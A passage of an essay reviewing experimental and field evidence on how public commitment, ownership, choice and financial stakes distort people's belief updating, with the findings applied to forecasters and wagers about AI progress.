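Writing on the pad produced 44% of the reduction that the signed sheet did, even though students knew that nobody else would ever see what they had written. Deutsch and Gerard think the pad kept people from misremembering their own first judgment after they had seen the others'. They were surprised that the unsigned sheet worked as well as the signed one, and guessed that people writing in ink felt that somebody might look, but nobody tested this. The sheet also kept all of a student's earlier answers in view, which might have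 been enough to make the student stick to them. Each row had only 11 to 13 students, so the exact figures should be given little weight, but the effect clearly increased from writing nothing to writing on the pad to writing on paper.

In both the line and pea experiments, the evidence was other people's opinions, and people who had first written down their own answer paid less attention to it. This made them more accurate about the lines, where the others were wrong, and less accurate about the peas, where the earlier group was nearly right. A researcher who has published a cautious forecast may likewise stay calm when colleagues get carried away by a product launch, but fail to listen when those colleagues have a point.

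Belonging to a team had a larger effect than any of this. Deutsch and Gerard told some students, who had written nothing down, that they were one of twenty groups and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. These students made an average of 12.47 errors in the lights' direction, about twice as many as students with no group, although every error reduced their group's chance of winning. Seven of the fifteen mentioned feeling obliged to the others. People in AI usually work for a company, a laboratory or a campaign, so their colleagues' expectations may distort their judgment as much as their own earlier statements do. Giving in also seemed to become a habit. Students who began with the harder version of the task, in which the lines disappeared before they answered, followed the group more often over the whole session than those who began with the easier version.

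### Arguing for a side assigned by lot

In all these experiments people stated their own opinion. Public figures also spend a lot of time arguing for theirs. Researchers can study the effect of arguing by itself in competitive debates, because organisers assign sides by lot. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The motions included subjects such as breaking up technology companies and funding geoengineering. Debaters learned their motion and side, prepared for 15 minutes, and debated for about an hour. They answered questions just before and after the debate.

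Some questions were about claims that would help one side if true. For a motion about free movement within the European Union, debaters estimated the probability that more than 35% of UK citizens in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. More accurate answers gave debaters a better chance of winning a cash prize. Before they learned their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs. After the 15 minutes of preparation, debaters who had to defend the motion gave claims that supported it a probability 7 points higher than debaters who had to attack it. Debaters' confidence that teams on their side would win in other rooms also rose by about 6 points.

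After an hour of hearing the opposing case, the gap in factual beliefs went from 7 points to 5, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and the gap in confidence did not shrink. The debaters had been listening, since they could name more arguments for the other side afterwards (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). The debates did bring left-leaning and right-leaning debaters closer together on the facts. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest this happened because many debaters were arguing against their own politics, whereas nobody was arguing against their assigned side. At the online tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate effect on factual beliefs remained the next day.

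At those tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues also set the prize for accuracy at either €5 or €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the €5 prize and 8.1 with the €50 prize. The margin of error was about six points either way, so this doesn't rule out an effect of prize size. The gap in confidence fell from 9 points to 5 with the larger prize, which could also be chance. The results still fit the earlier theoretical point that a modest error loses little money under an accuracy payment. Compared with judges who had no side, debaters lost an average of 19 cents with the €5 prize and €2 with the €50 prize.

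The effect on factual beliefs was less than half as large for debaters with above-median experience as for the others, but the effect on confidence in their side was just as large. If AI researchers are similar, expertise would protect their judgment of factual questions, such as a system's score on a published test, much more than their judgment of how strong the overall case for fast progress is.

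The neutral judges' answers fell between those of the two sides, so each side had probably moved three or four points. By Bayes' rule, a move from 50% to 53.5% corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.15, which is very weak. In the earlier example, a bettor stopped at 50% when an ordinary person would have reached about 62%. To produce that gap, commitment would have to have between three and four times the effect of the debaters' 15 minutes of preparation, measured by weight of evidence.

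### Which results have held up

Schwardmann and colleagues compared their results with seven earlier laboratory studies of self-persuasion and found that their own average effect was 21% as large. They suggest the gap arises because journals prefer striking results and because laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easy to sway. Either reason would also apply to much of the older psychological research on commitment. The pea experiment was small, so its effect could also be overstated, although the 2018 article found the effect again.

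Cognitive dissonance has been studied the longest and has held up worst under re-examination. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the 39-laboratory test in which freedom to refuse made no difference. The test followed the design of a 1983 experiment with ten people in each condition. In that experiment, people who felt free to refuse changed their attitude by 2.4 standard deviations more than people who did not, an enormous effect for psychology. In the replication, students argued for something unpopular, in most places higher tuition fees, and the difference was −0.03 standard deviations. The students did notice how free they were. On a nine-point scale, those with a choice rated their freedom to decline at 6.5, and those without rated it at 4.4.

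Writing the arguments at all produced a shift of 0.26 standard deviations compared with students who had written about something else, or 0.31 if one counts the change since a survey taken weeks earlier. Schwardmann and colleagues had found a shift of 0.26 standard deviations in factual beliefs between the two sides of a debate. Both studies were large and preregistered, and although they used different tasks and different people, both found that arguing a case had an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is probably the most trustworthy estimate in this literature.

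Discomfort doesn't seem to explain why the students moved towards the position they had argued. Those who argued against their own view did report feeling more conflicted, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the students who felt worst moved least, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Vaidis and colleagues don't rule out dissonance, because they had not designed the study to test the role of feelings. The students may instead have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments. Among the debaters, too, the tendency to think up more arguments for their own side accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence.

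If thinking up arguments is the cause, the amount of arguing should matter more than the bet itself. An essayist who defends a timeline every week, with or without money at stake, should persuade themselves more than someone who makes a single bet and never mentions it again.

An older experiment suggests that being paid to speak makes people easier to persuade afterwards. In *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, Kiesler and Sakumura (1966) paid people different amounts to do something consistent with their beliefs, then gave them all a strong message against those beliefs. Those who were paid more resisted it less. The proposed explanation is that a large payment makes the act feel less like one's own commitment. If so, an unpaid blogger would be harder to persuade than a company's spokesperson. However, this explanation resembles the one about free choice, which failed in the 39 laboratories,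 so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The best-known story about failed predictions has also been discredited. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, the leader of a small American group, predicted a catastrophic flood and told her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter reported in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that when nothing happened, the group believed more firmly than before and began to recruit. The book became a founding text of dissonance theory, and its story is easy to use to mock a forecaster whose date for AI has passed.

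Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives and reached the opposite conclusion: Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. According to Kelly, the researchers also fabricated psychic messages and covertly manipulated members, and Riecken, who had posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted to having "precipitated" the climactic events. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* adds that Kelly also used periodicals of the time and traced the members' later lives. One historian's reading of one group doesn't show how often people abandon a failed prophecy, but it leaves the claim that public failure makes believers more fervent without its most famous example. The controlled experiments never showed that effect either. In the pea experiment, participants who changed their estimates moved towards the hint, though too little.

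### From students to AI experts

Almost all the participants were students, and being wrong cost them a few euros at most. An AI commentator may lose readers, funding or a job by changing position or by being visibly wrong. These risks have opposite effects on willingness to change position, and none of the experiments shows which effect grows faster as the stakes rise.

The time scale also differs, since the longest follow-up here is one day, in the debating study, and AI forecasters hold their positions for years. The debating study doesn't support assuming that ten years of arguing would produce a far larger shift than 15 minutes of preparation, because another hour of arguing did not widen the gap in the debaters' factual beliefs. But the debaters faced an opponent during that hour, and no experiment here covers people who write mostly for readers who agree with them.

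Experts may also have good reasons to ignore a hint. Five of the 28 people in the peas experiment were right to trust their own first estimate over the earlier group's average, and an AI researcher with inside knowledge of a system could easily be in that position. Falk and Zimmermann could tell the five from the other 23 because they knew how many peas there were. Nobody yet knows the answer to a claim about AI in 2035, so nobody can tell a stubborn expert from a well-informed one until the claim is resolved. Experts also choose their positions, whereas the debaters were assigned theirs at random, so strong earlier beliefs may explain some of an expert's stubbornness.

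The direction of the effect and how little it takes to produce it seem most likely to carry over. People moved away from the evidence after writing one number on a sheet, or after spending 15 minutes preparing an assigned case they knew to be arbitrary. Professionals with strong reasons to be accurate, such as AI researchers, would probably show some of the effect too.

It is less clear that a distorted belief would change anyone's view of safeguards. Schwardmann and colleagues also measured what debaters cared about by asking them to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Just before the debate, the two sides already differed by 7 points in their beliefs about the facts but divided the money almost identically, and debaters' politics made nearly four times as much difference to the division as their assigned side did. After the debate, the two sides' divisions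 differed by only a fifth of one step on a nine-step scale.

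## Experiments on having money at stake

In the commitment experiments, people earned money for accurate answers or for being picked, but none of them owned anything that would gain value if a particular answer proved right. Shareholders in AI companies and people with open bets do own something like that. Economists have imitated their position by giving people small investments and recording how they respond to news about those investments.

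### Owners over-react to news

Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2019), in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*, set up an online market with six imaginary goods, each priced at 100 points. Participants spent all their points on three of them. In each of 15 rounds, the price of each good rose by 6% or fell by 5%. A good's quality was its fixed chance of rising, which participants weren't told and had to estimate every round for all six goods. They earned more if their own goods ended at a high price, and could earn another $1 for an accurate estimate. The goods looked identical when people bought them, so only luck decided whether a person owned high-quality or low-quality ones.

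The best estimate depends only on how often a good has risen and fallen, and participants could see both counts. From the answers in the first two rounds, Hartzmark and colleagues worked out that the average participant started as if they had already seen 2.62 rises and 2.62 falls. After u real rises and d real falls, Bayes' rule gives

estimated quality = (2.62 + u) / (5.24 + u + d)

A good that has risen seven times in ten rounds should get an estimate of 9.62/15.24, or 63%, whatever the order of the rises and falls.

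People's estimates for goods they didn't own closely matched this formula. For goods they owned, estimates moved about 20% further than they should have, in both directions. When a good had gained more than 20% since the start, owners rated its quality about 5 points higher than non-owners who had seen the same prices. When it had lost value, owners rated it about 2 points lower. Wishful thinking doesn't explain the low ratings after losses, because it would make owners too hopeful whatever happened.

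Hartzmark and colleagues left out 188 of the 598 participants because their estimates did not clearly follow prices. The pattern was the same, though noisier, with everyone included. It also appeared in a group that received its three goods at random instead of buying them.

The proposed explanation is that owning something draws attention to the latest news about it. Among goods with the same overall gain or loss, the most recent price change affected people's estimates by two or three points more if they owned the good, although the order of the changes carries no information. To test the explanation, the researchers had another group buy three goods as before but give estimates only for the three they had not bought. This directed their attention to the goods they didn't own, and they over-reacted to news about those goods at least as much as the original owners had to news about their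 own.

This finding weakens the usual argument that betting improves judgment by making people follow the evidence more closely. Close attention helps people who know how much weight each piece of news deserves, but others may give too much weight to whatever came last. The finding also suggests that a journalist who reports on every new AI model could overreact as much as a shareholder does, even without owning shares.

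The same thing happened with real objects. Hartzmark and colleagues gave people one of two portable phone chargers and showed them customers' star ratings for both. Without ratings, on average, owners wanted $34.47 to give up a charger and non-owners would pay $28.93. This gap roughly doubled after five-star ratings and disappeared after poor ones.

Outside the laboratory, a University of Michigan survey asked Americans how likely the stock market was to rise over the next year. Respondents became more optimistic after a strong quarter, but the answers of those who owned stocks moved about twice as much. From 2002 to 2019, strong returns tended to be followed by weaker ones, so the owners' answers moved further in the wrong direction. However, people choose whether to own stocks, and those who do may pay more attention to the market anyway.

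### Choosers hold on to their beliefs

In Hartzmark's market, people bought goods before they knew anything about them, whereas most AI investors and most people who make wagers have looked at some evidence first. Krusper (2022), in *The Effect of Choice on Beliefs and Markets*, reports a joint experiment with Gergely Hajdu in which participants saw evidence before they owned anything. They watched the prices of six investments for four rounds and estimated their quality, under nearly the same rules as in Hartzmark's market. Then, without warning, about half of them had to choose three investments to own, while the others received the three with the highest prices. Most choosers picked those three too, so the two groups owned much the same investments and differed mainly in whether they had chosen them. Everyone then gave estimates for another 16 rounds.

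People who had received their investments changed their estimates by an average of 4.1 points in the direction of each price change. People who had chosen their investments changed theirs by 3.2 points, or 22% less. The difference was similar for good and bad news, and for investments people owned and those they didn't, but it was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). In a further analysis, people who had received their investments updated their estimates very nearly as Bayes' rule prescribes, while those who had chosen gave too much weight to their beliefs from the previous round.

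Attention doesn't explain this difference, since choosers spent no more time on the task than the others and remembered earlier prices equally well. Krusper suggests that people who chose among the options may assume they studied them carefully, and so see less need to learn from new prices. He also points out that people who choose based on evidence, rather than blindly, can be proud of being clever and not just lucky. The experiment did not test either idea.

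In the earlier example, evidence should move a person from 25% to 75%, a change of 50 points. If these experiments carried over exactly, someone who had inherited shares in an AI company would move 60 points, to 85%, while someone who had picked the shares after studying the industry would move 39 points, to 64%. The people who chose their investments also owned them, yet they still under-reacted, which suggests that a deliberate choice matters more than ownership when a person has both.

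These figures make the contrast look clearer than it is. In Krusper's experiment, the people who received investments over-reacted slightly more to price falls if they owned the investment, but not to price rises. The investments they owned were also the ones that had done best so far. The experiment therefore supports the claim that choosing makes people slower to change their minds, but only partly supports the claim that owning makes them quicker.

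Choosing can also distort a belief before any new evidence arrives. Hajdu and Krusper (2024), in *How Does Choice Affect Beliefs?*, had people compare two portfolios and estimate the chance that each would pay out. Some chose which one to own and others received one. Choosing widened the gap between the two estimates by 5.1 points, almost entirely because people thought worse of the portfolio they had rejected. In Krusper's earlier thesis, the gap widened by only 2 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The effect disappeared when people knew they would have to choose but wrote down their estimates before choosing.

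Rejecting the view that AI will progress quickly may therefore immediately make someone consider it slightly less likely. Suppose their probability falls from 25% to 20%. If they then update correctly on the new evidence, which has a likelihood ratio of nine, they end at 69% instead of 75%. An observer who checked only how they responded to the evidence would find no error.

### Confidence at the betting window

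In 1968 the psychologists Knox and Inkster asked people at a racetrack how confident they were that their horse would win, some just before they bet and others just after. *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets* (DePalma, 2007) quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who reports that people who had just bet were much more confident, though nothing about the horse had changed.

This fits what Hajdu and Krusper found. Only one horse can win, so bettors who think less of the horses they rejected must think more of their own. Likewise, in an AI wager, a lower opinion of the other side's case means a higher opinion of one's own.

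Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977) found a similar result in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*. They interviewed visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition either before or after the visitors paid to play games of pure chance, and those who had already paid were more confident. Better information can't explain the difference, because nothing a player learns can help predict the outcome of such a game.

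Stevick, Martin and Showalter (1991), in *Importance of Decision and Postdecision Dissonance*, surveyed 129 bettors at a track in West Virginia and found the same effect. They expected it to be stronger for larger bets, because cognitive dissonance theory predicts more discomfort when more is at stake, but it did not differ significantly between bets above and below $5.

None of these studies randomly assigned people to bet or not. Someone who loses confidence at the last moment and walks away can be in the group that researchers question before the bet, but never in the group they question after it, so the second group could look more confident even if nobody's opinion changed. Hajdu and Krusper's experiment doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the effect is real.

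A wager of a few hundred dollars between two AI researchers resembles these bets more than staking a career does. If bet size makes little difference, even a token wager could raise both sides' confidence. The terms they agreed on would then reflect their beliefs before the bet better than their current ones.

### Earning more if one side wins

A series of experiments on lawsuits gave people a reason to want one answer and a reward for finding the right one. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), 98 business students read the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The plaintiff wanted $100,000. The students were randomly assigned to play the plaintiff or the defendant. A real judge had read the same pages and awarded $30,560, and the students earned money or marks for guessing that figure. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Every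 five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they failed to settle, the judge's figure applied. The final result counted towards their course grade.

Among students who received no further instructions, plaintiffs' guesses were on average $21,783 higher than defendants' guesses, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. In pairs that failed to settle, the two students' guesses about the judge's decision differed by $41,800 on average, compared with $6,562 in pairs that settled. The misjudgment was therefore expensive, and it occurred despite the reward for accuracy.

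Babcock and colleagues asked another group to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. In that group, the gap between the two sides' guesses shrank to $4,676, and only 4% of pairs failed to settle. The instructions also mentioned that judges' awards often disappoint both plaintiffs and defendants, which may have brought the guesses closer without anyone thinking harder about the case. But in an earlier experiment, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves.

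*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to people evaluating information selectively. The best evidence for this is a 1995 experiment in which some students learned their side before reading the documents and others only afterwards. Both groups had the same money at stake when they negotiated, but those who knew their side while reading settled less often. If that is right, a stake does the most harm when people have it before they look at the evidence. Someone who studies the risks of AI before joining an AI company would then be better placed to judge them than a colleague who starts reading about them after joining.

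In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. The effect was in the same direction but much smaller, and their statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication a success, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments for their own side fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

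In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), law students showed a substantial bias within 40 minutes of learning which side they would argue. It made no difference to remind them that predictions call for more neutrality than advocacy. A later version of the paper (Spamann, 2024) also cites evidence that practising lawyers' predictions favour their own clients, but notes that lawyers choose whom to work for, so some may have taken cases they already believed in.

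### Betting on a danger

All of these stakes concern prices, races and damages. The closest experiments on whether betting changes people's concern about a large danger are about climate change. In *Participating in a climate prediction market increases concern about global warming*, Cerf, Matz and MacIver (2023) gave people $20 to bet on events such as the number of wildfires in California by a certain date, and measured their concern about the climate before and afterwards.

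The first study ran for two months in 2018, with 143 Americans who either firmly believed in global warming or firmly rejected it. About half, chosen at random, could bet against each other. For example, one person could offer to bet 55 cents that something would happen, and if another bet 45 cents that it wouldn't, the winner took the dollar. The other participants did nothing during that time.

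Betting had no overall effect on concern about climate change (p = 0.976). Among the bettors, concern rose more in those who won more bets, but Cerf and colleagues found this link only after the main test showed no effect, and nobody had assigned people to win. Someone who follows climate news closely might both win more bets and become more worried. The link was also equally strong for believers and sceptics, which is odd if sceptics won by betting against signs of warming. Cerf and colleagues acknowledge that winning may just have put people in a better mood towards the subject.

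For the second study, in 2022, the researchers recruited people with a wider range of views but excluded anyone whose concern was already at or near the maximum, since it had little room to rise. They randomly assigned 1,005 people to bet either on the climate or on sport and entertainment, with one new question a day for 35 days and a limit of $1 per bet. The analysis covers the 664 who placed at least 15 bets, wagered at least $10 and completed the final survey.

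Climate bettors ended 0.12 points higher on a seven-point scale of concern than sport and entertainment bettors (p = 0.007), whether or not they had won money. That is about 0.08 standard deviations, less than a third of the shift that an hour of preparation and debate produced in debaters' beliefs. Support for climate action rose by 0.13 points, and by more among conservatives. The clearest difference was in knowledge: climate bettors answered an average of 10.0 questions correctly, compared with 8.4 for the others. Depending on the measure, betting on the climate explained between 1% and 7% of the variation in people's answers.

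Leaving out the light bettors weakens the comparison, because the lottery made the two groups alike at the start but people chose how much to bet. The two groups lost similar shares (32% of climate bettors and 36% of the others), but may have lost different kinds of people. People who find climate change tedious or exaggerated may have tired of a month of questions about it, while people who tired of sport probably had no particular view of the climate. That would leave climate bettors who were more receptive to begin with.

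Of the 524 people in the climate group, 356 remained in the analysis. If betting had no effect on the 168 who dropped out, the average effect on the whole group would be about 0.08 points instead of 0.12. If those 168 became about a quarter of a point less concerned than the people who dropped out of the other group, the overall effect would be about zero.

The study also can't show that the money mattered. Climate bettors spent five weeks looking at charts of carbon dioxide, wildfires and ice, while the other group spent them on sport and entertainment. A third group that saw the same climate questions without betting would have separated the effect of the money from the effect of the subject. Without that group, the gain in knowledge could have come from reading about the climate every day.

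The sceptical side won most of the early bets in 2022 because of the thresholds Cerf and colleagues had chosen. Participants bet more cautiously afterwards, yet their concern about climate change still rose. This suggests that they did not treat each result as a verdict on climate change, which was sensible, because a month of wildfires is weak evidence about the next fifty years. Their concern was probably a response to the subject matter more than to the results. A market with a daily question about AI accidents might likewise make people more worried about AI even if most of the accidents never happened, and one with a daily question about medical discoveries might make them less worried.

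*Participating in a climate futures market increases support for costly climate policies*, a short paper for policymakers by Cerf, Matz and MacIver, proposes running such markets on a large scale and suggests that they could also help with other controversial subjects. A rise of 0.12 points is weak support for that, especially as nobody has checked whether it lasts. The paper also counts greater concern as progress because climate science supports that concern. There is no agreed answer on the risk of an AI catastrophe, so a rise in concern among bettors would not show whether their judgment had improved.

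### Which stakes sharpen judgment

The investment and lawsuit experiments both paid people for accurate estimates, but the estimates were still distorted. The distortions differed because the evidence differed. In Hartzmark's market, the evidence was a count of rises and falls, which leaves little room for interpretation, and owners erred in both directions. In the lawsuit, the evidence was 27 pages of conflicting testimony, and each side erred in the direction that suited it. Errors in one direction accumulate over time, whereas errors like the owners' tend to cancel out.

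Evidence about what AI systems can do is often more like the count, as when a model's score on a published test rises from one year to the next. Evidence about whether they will cause a catastrophe is more like the testimony, because people have to decide which arguments matter and how much. A financial stake should therefore make people's capability claims volatile and push their risk estimates steadily towards the answer that pays. Choice had a different effect, making people slow to learn even from a simple count, so someone who has publicly chosen a timeline after much thought may be slow to accept even plain test results.

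The best evidence that stakes sharpen judgment is that the climate bettors became more knowledgeable. They made many small, anonymous bets on questions that outside sources settled within days or weeks, and they had no reputation to protect. A public wager on AI in 2030 has almost none of these features. It is a single bet on a distant question, and both parties have already made their views public. Bets on next month's AI test results would be closer to the climate market and would probably teach people something about AI capabilities, but little about catastrophe.

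These experiments don't show how a stake as large as a salary or shareholding would affect people's judgment, and an experiment that put someone's livelihood at risk would be unethical and too expensive.

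## Records of professional forecasters who were wrong in public

The experiments on commitment and money mostly involved students, small sums and short periods. Professional forecasters have records that go back decades, and some publish under their own names and can lose clients when they are wrong. But they were not randomly assigned their positions, so researchers have to rule out other explanations for their behaviour in other ways.

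### Analysts who strayed from the crowd

Sell-side stock analysts work for brokerage firms and publish forecasts of companies' earnings. Companies report earnings every three months, so analysts soon find out when they are wrong. Beshears and Milkman (2011), in *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?*, studied what analysts do after an earnings report shows that their forecasts differed from their peers' in the wrong direction.

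They illustrate this with two imaginary analysts. Analyst A forecasts earnings of $1.10 a share for the first quarter and $4.40 for the year. Analyst B forecasts $1.00 and $4.00, and the consensus (the median of all analysts' forecasts) for the quarter is also $1.00. The company then reports $0.90. Replacing the quarterly forecast with the actual figure lowers A's forecast for the year to $4.20 and B's to $3.90. B concludes that the rest of the year will be worse too and cuts further to $3.84, while A cuts only to $4.19.

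Beshears and Milkman's data run from January 1990 to March 2008 and cover 6,202 analysts, 3,513 companies, and 130,499 cases in which an analyst published a full-year forecast both before and after a quarterly report. They measured an analyst's distance from the consensus in standard deviations of all the forecasts for that company, so a ten-cent gap counts for more when the other analysts nearly agree. They focused on analysts who had strayed from the consensus in the opposite direction from the quarterly result, because those who had strayed in the right direction had good reason to stand by their forecasts.

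On a $100 share, analysts at the consensus changed their full-year forecast by 5.7 cents for every extra 10 cents by which their quarterly forecast had missed. Analysts who were one standard deviation from the consensus on the wrong side changed theirs by 3.8 cents, a third less. In the earlier example, an ordinary person who should go from 25% to 75% goes to about 62%. Someone who responded a third less would stop at 50%. Earnings forecasts and probabilities differ, so this gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

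The one-third figure describes how strongly analysts respond to each extra cent of error, and it doesn't mean that wrong outliers always revise less. The same regression also gives outliers an extra revision of about 3 cents whatever the size of the miss, perhaps because they drift back towards the crowd anyway. By these estimates, they revise less than consensus analysts only after missing by more than about 17 cents on a $100 share. The median miss among all analysts was 7 cents and the average 19. Outliers are therefore more stubborn only after large misses, the opposite of what Falk and Zimmermann's model of reputation predicts. In that model, people hold their position while the evidence is ambiguous and give way when it becomes strong. However, a straight-line regression can't detect a sudden change of mind after a very large miss, and Beshears and Milkman excluded the most extreme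 cases.

### Were the stubborn analysts right, or well paid?

An analyst who ignores a bad quarter may know something that other analysts don't. Beshears and Milkman tested this by recalculating each full-year forecast as if wrong outliers had responded to the surprise as strongly as consensus analysts do. The recalculated forecasts were more accurate on average (p < 0.001), and accuracy would have been highest if the outliers had responded slightly more strongly than consensus analysts. Some outliers surely had good private information, but as a group they gave it too much weight.

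The loss of accuracy was small. For an analyst one standard deviation from the mean who had missed by the average 19 cents, the correction is less than 4 cents on a $100 share, compared with an average error of 64 cents in full-year forecasts.

The pattern could also arise if stubborn people are more likely to take unusual positions. The researchers therefore compared each analyst's revisions for a company with the same analyst's other revisions for that company, which removes any fixed difference in temperament. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the pattern either. An analyst who had neglected a company might be both far from the consensus and slow to revise, but the results hardly changed when the researchers limited the sample to quarterly forecasts that analysts had revised within 15 days of the quarter's end. Some selection remains, because the data include only analysts who published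 new forecasts in the quarter after the report. If those who went quiet or dropped the company were the most embarrassed, the true effect on judgment could be larger.

The third possibility is that stubbornness is rewarded, as it is in Falk and Zimmermann's model. *Institutional Investor* magazine surveys analysts' clients every year and names an "All-America" team, and a place on it goes with higher pay. For awards from 1998 to 2007, an analyst with no earlier award and average habits had a 4.0% chance of being at least a runner-up. An analyst who stuck to wrong outlying forecasts one standard deviation more often than average had a chance of about 3.7%. The penalty was about the same when the stubborn forecast turned out to be the better one. However, analysts who were on the wrong side of the consensus more often were more likely to win, after controlling for stubbornness and overall accuracy.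 Clients seem to have liked analysts who departed from the consensus, but not those who then refused to revise their forecasts.

Beshears and Milkman call this part of their work exploratory. They could match only 204 of the 432 brokerage firms to their names, and an award is an indirect measure of pay. But another result also counts against a financial motive. In 2002 and 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated analysts' conflicts of interest, and firms then cut the link between analysts' pay and investment banking fees. Analysts were equally stubborn before and after.

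Commitment is therefore a plausible explanation of what remains, but so is anchoring on one's previous number. The comparison also can't measure distortion as defined here, because every analyst in it had published a forecast, including those at the consensus. It shows the effect of publicly departing from the consensus, not the effect of publishing a forecast at all.

### A tournament that rewarded revision

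From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events, with questions such as whether a particular leader would lose power by a given date. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) analysed the records of the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, in *Small steps to accuracy*. The team's volunteers made more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. The main analysis covers 481 questions and 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions.

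The tournament used the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

2 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5, and a forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. Each forecast counted every day until the person changed it, so a forecaster who put off an honest revision was penalized each day. The average participant made only two forecasts per question, and the second differed from the first by about 20 percentage points.

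Atanasov and colleagues measured how often forecasters revised their forecasts, how far they moved them, and how often they re-entered the same number. They measured these habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, then repeated this with many random splits.

| Habit | One standard deviation below average | Predicted score | One standard deviation above average | Predicted score |
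|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeated the last one | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The best forecasters revised often and in small steps. People who often re-entered their last forecast were slightly less accurate than others at the start, and the gap had grown a little by the end. Re-entering a forecast is the closest thing in the tournament to sticking to a position, but the evidence linking it to lower accuracy is weak. The link was no longer distinguishable from chance after controlling for intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness, and it did not appear among superforecasters working in teams.

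This doesn't show that small revisions make people accurate, because people who made small revisions already had better first forecasts and needed to change them less. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with all revisions 30% smaller, and final scores got worse by up to 4%. With revisions 20–30% larger, scores improved by about 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. Advising a commentator to revise in small steps would therefore probably make their forecasts less accurate.

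Forecasters who revised often were no better than others at the start but clearly better at the end. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links, so it is hard to tell whether revising helped them or whether they knew more.

The tournament included one true experiment. The organisers gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in skills such as using historical frequencies and combining sources. The training improved accuracy by 8–10%, and trained people's revisions were 12% smaller. Because of the random selection, we can conclude that training caused both changes, but not that the smaller revisions caused the better accuracy. The training may have improved first forecasts and so left less to correct.

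Small revisions may also suit world politics better than AI, because the situations behind most of the questions changed gradually. Atanasov and colleagues mention sport and drug trials as fields where a single event can justify a large revision. AI has had such events too. In 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad years earlier than forecasters had expected, and a ten-point revision in response would have been far too small.

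The median participant under-reacted slightly and would have been more accurate with revisions about 10% larger. Participants had little to lose by revising. They did not see one another's forecasts, the organisers listed only the fifty most accurate on a leaderboard, and the gift certificates of $150 or $250 did not depend on accuracy. The result fits the idea that people revise well when revising carries no penalty, but the study had no comparison group with a public reputation at stake.

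### Experts and their excuses

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who also worked on the tournament, had earlier spent almost 20 years collecting predictions from political and economic experts. Collins reviews the resulting book in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts typically had a doctorate and 12 years' experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three outcomes, for example that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. They did barely better than if they had given each outcome an equal chance, and worse than if they had simply assumed that the recent past would continue.

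Forecasters' accuracy varied with their style of thinking but not with their experience. Those Tetlock called "foxes" were more accurate than those he called "hedgehogs", terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand ideas and piece together evidence that may conflict.

Foxes also changed their minds more than hedgehogs. Tetlock used the odds that experts had placed on possible outcomes to calculate how far they should have moved under Bayes' rule when a result surprised them. Foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. In the running example, where the right move is from 25% to 75%, a fox would stop just under 55% and a hedgehog just under 35%. In some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. Using the experts' own odds matters because people can honestly disagree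 about how much an event should count.

Part of the problem arose before any event took place. Unless asked, few of the experts considered how likely the event would be if their own view was wrong, so they had only one of the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio. If an impressive AI demonstration had a 10% chance of happening on the sceptical view and a 90% chance on the other, it is strong evidence against the sceptical view. A sceptic may miss this by considering only that the demonstration could have happened on the sceptical view too.

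When their predictions failed, the experts commonly said that they had nearly been right, or that they had made "the right mistake" because it was better to be safe than sorry. Some hedgehogs said the questions covered too short a period to show the long-term trends they had in mind. CXO Advisory's summary of the book also lists being wrong about the timing and having bad luck. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had, which removed the need for an excuse, though foxes did this less.

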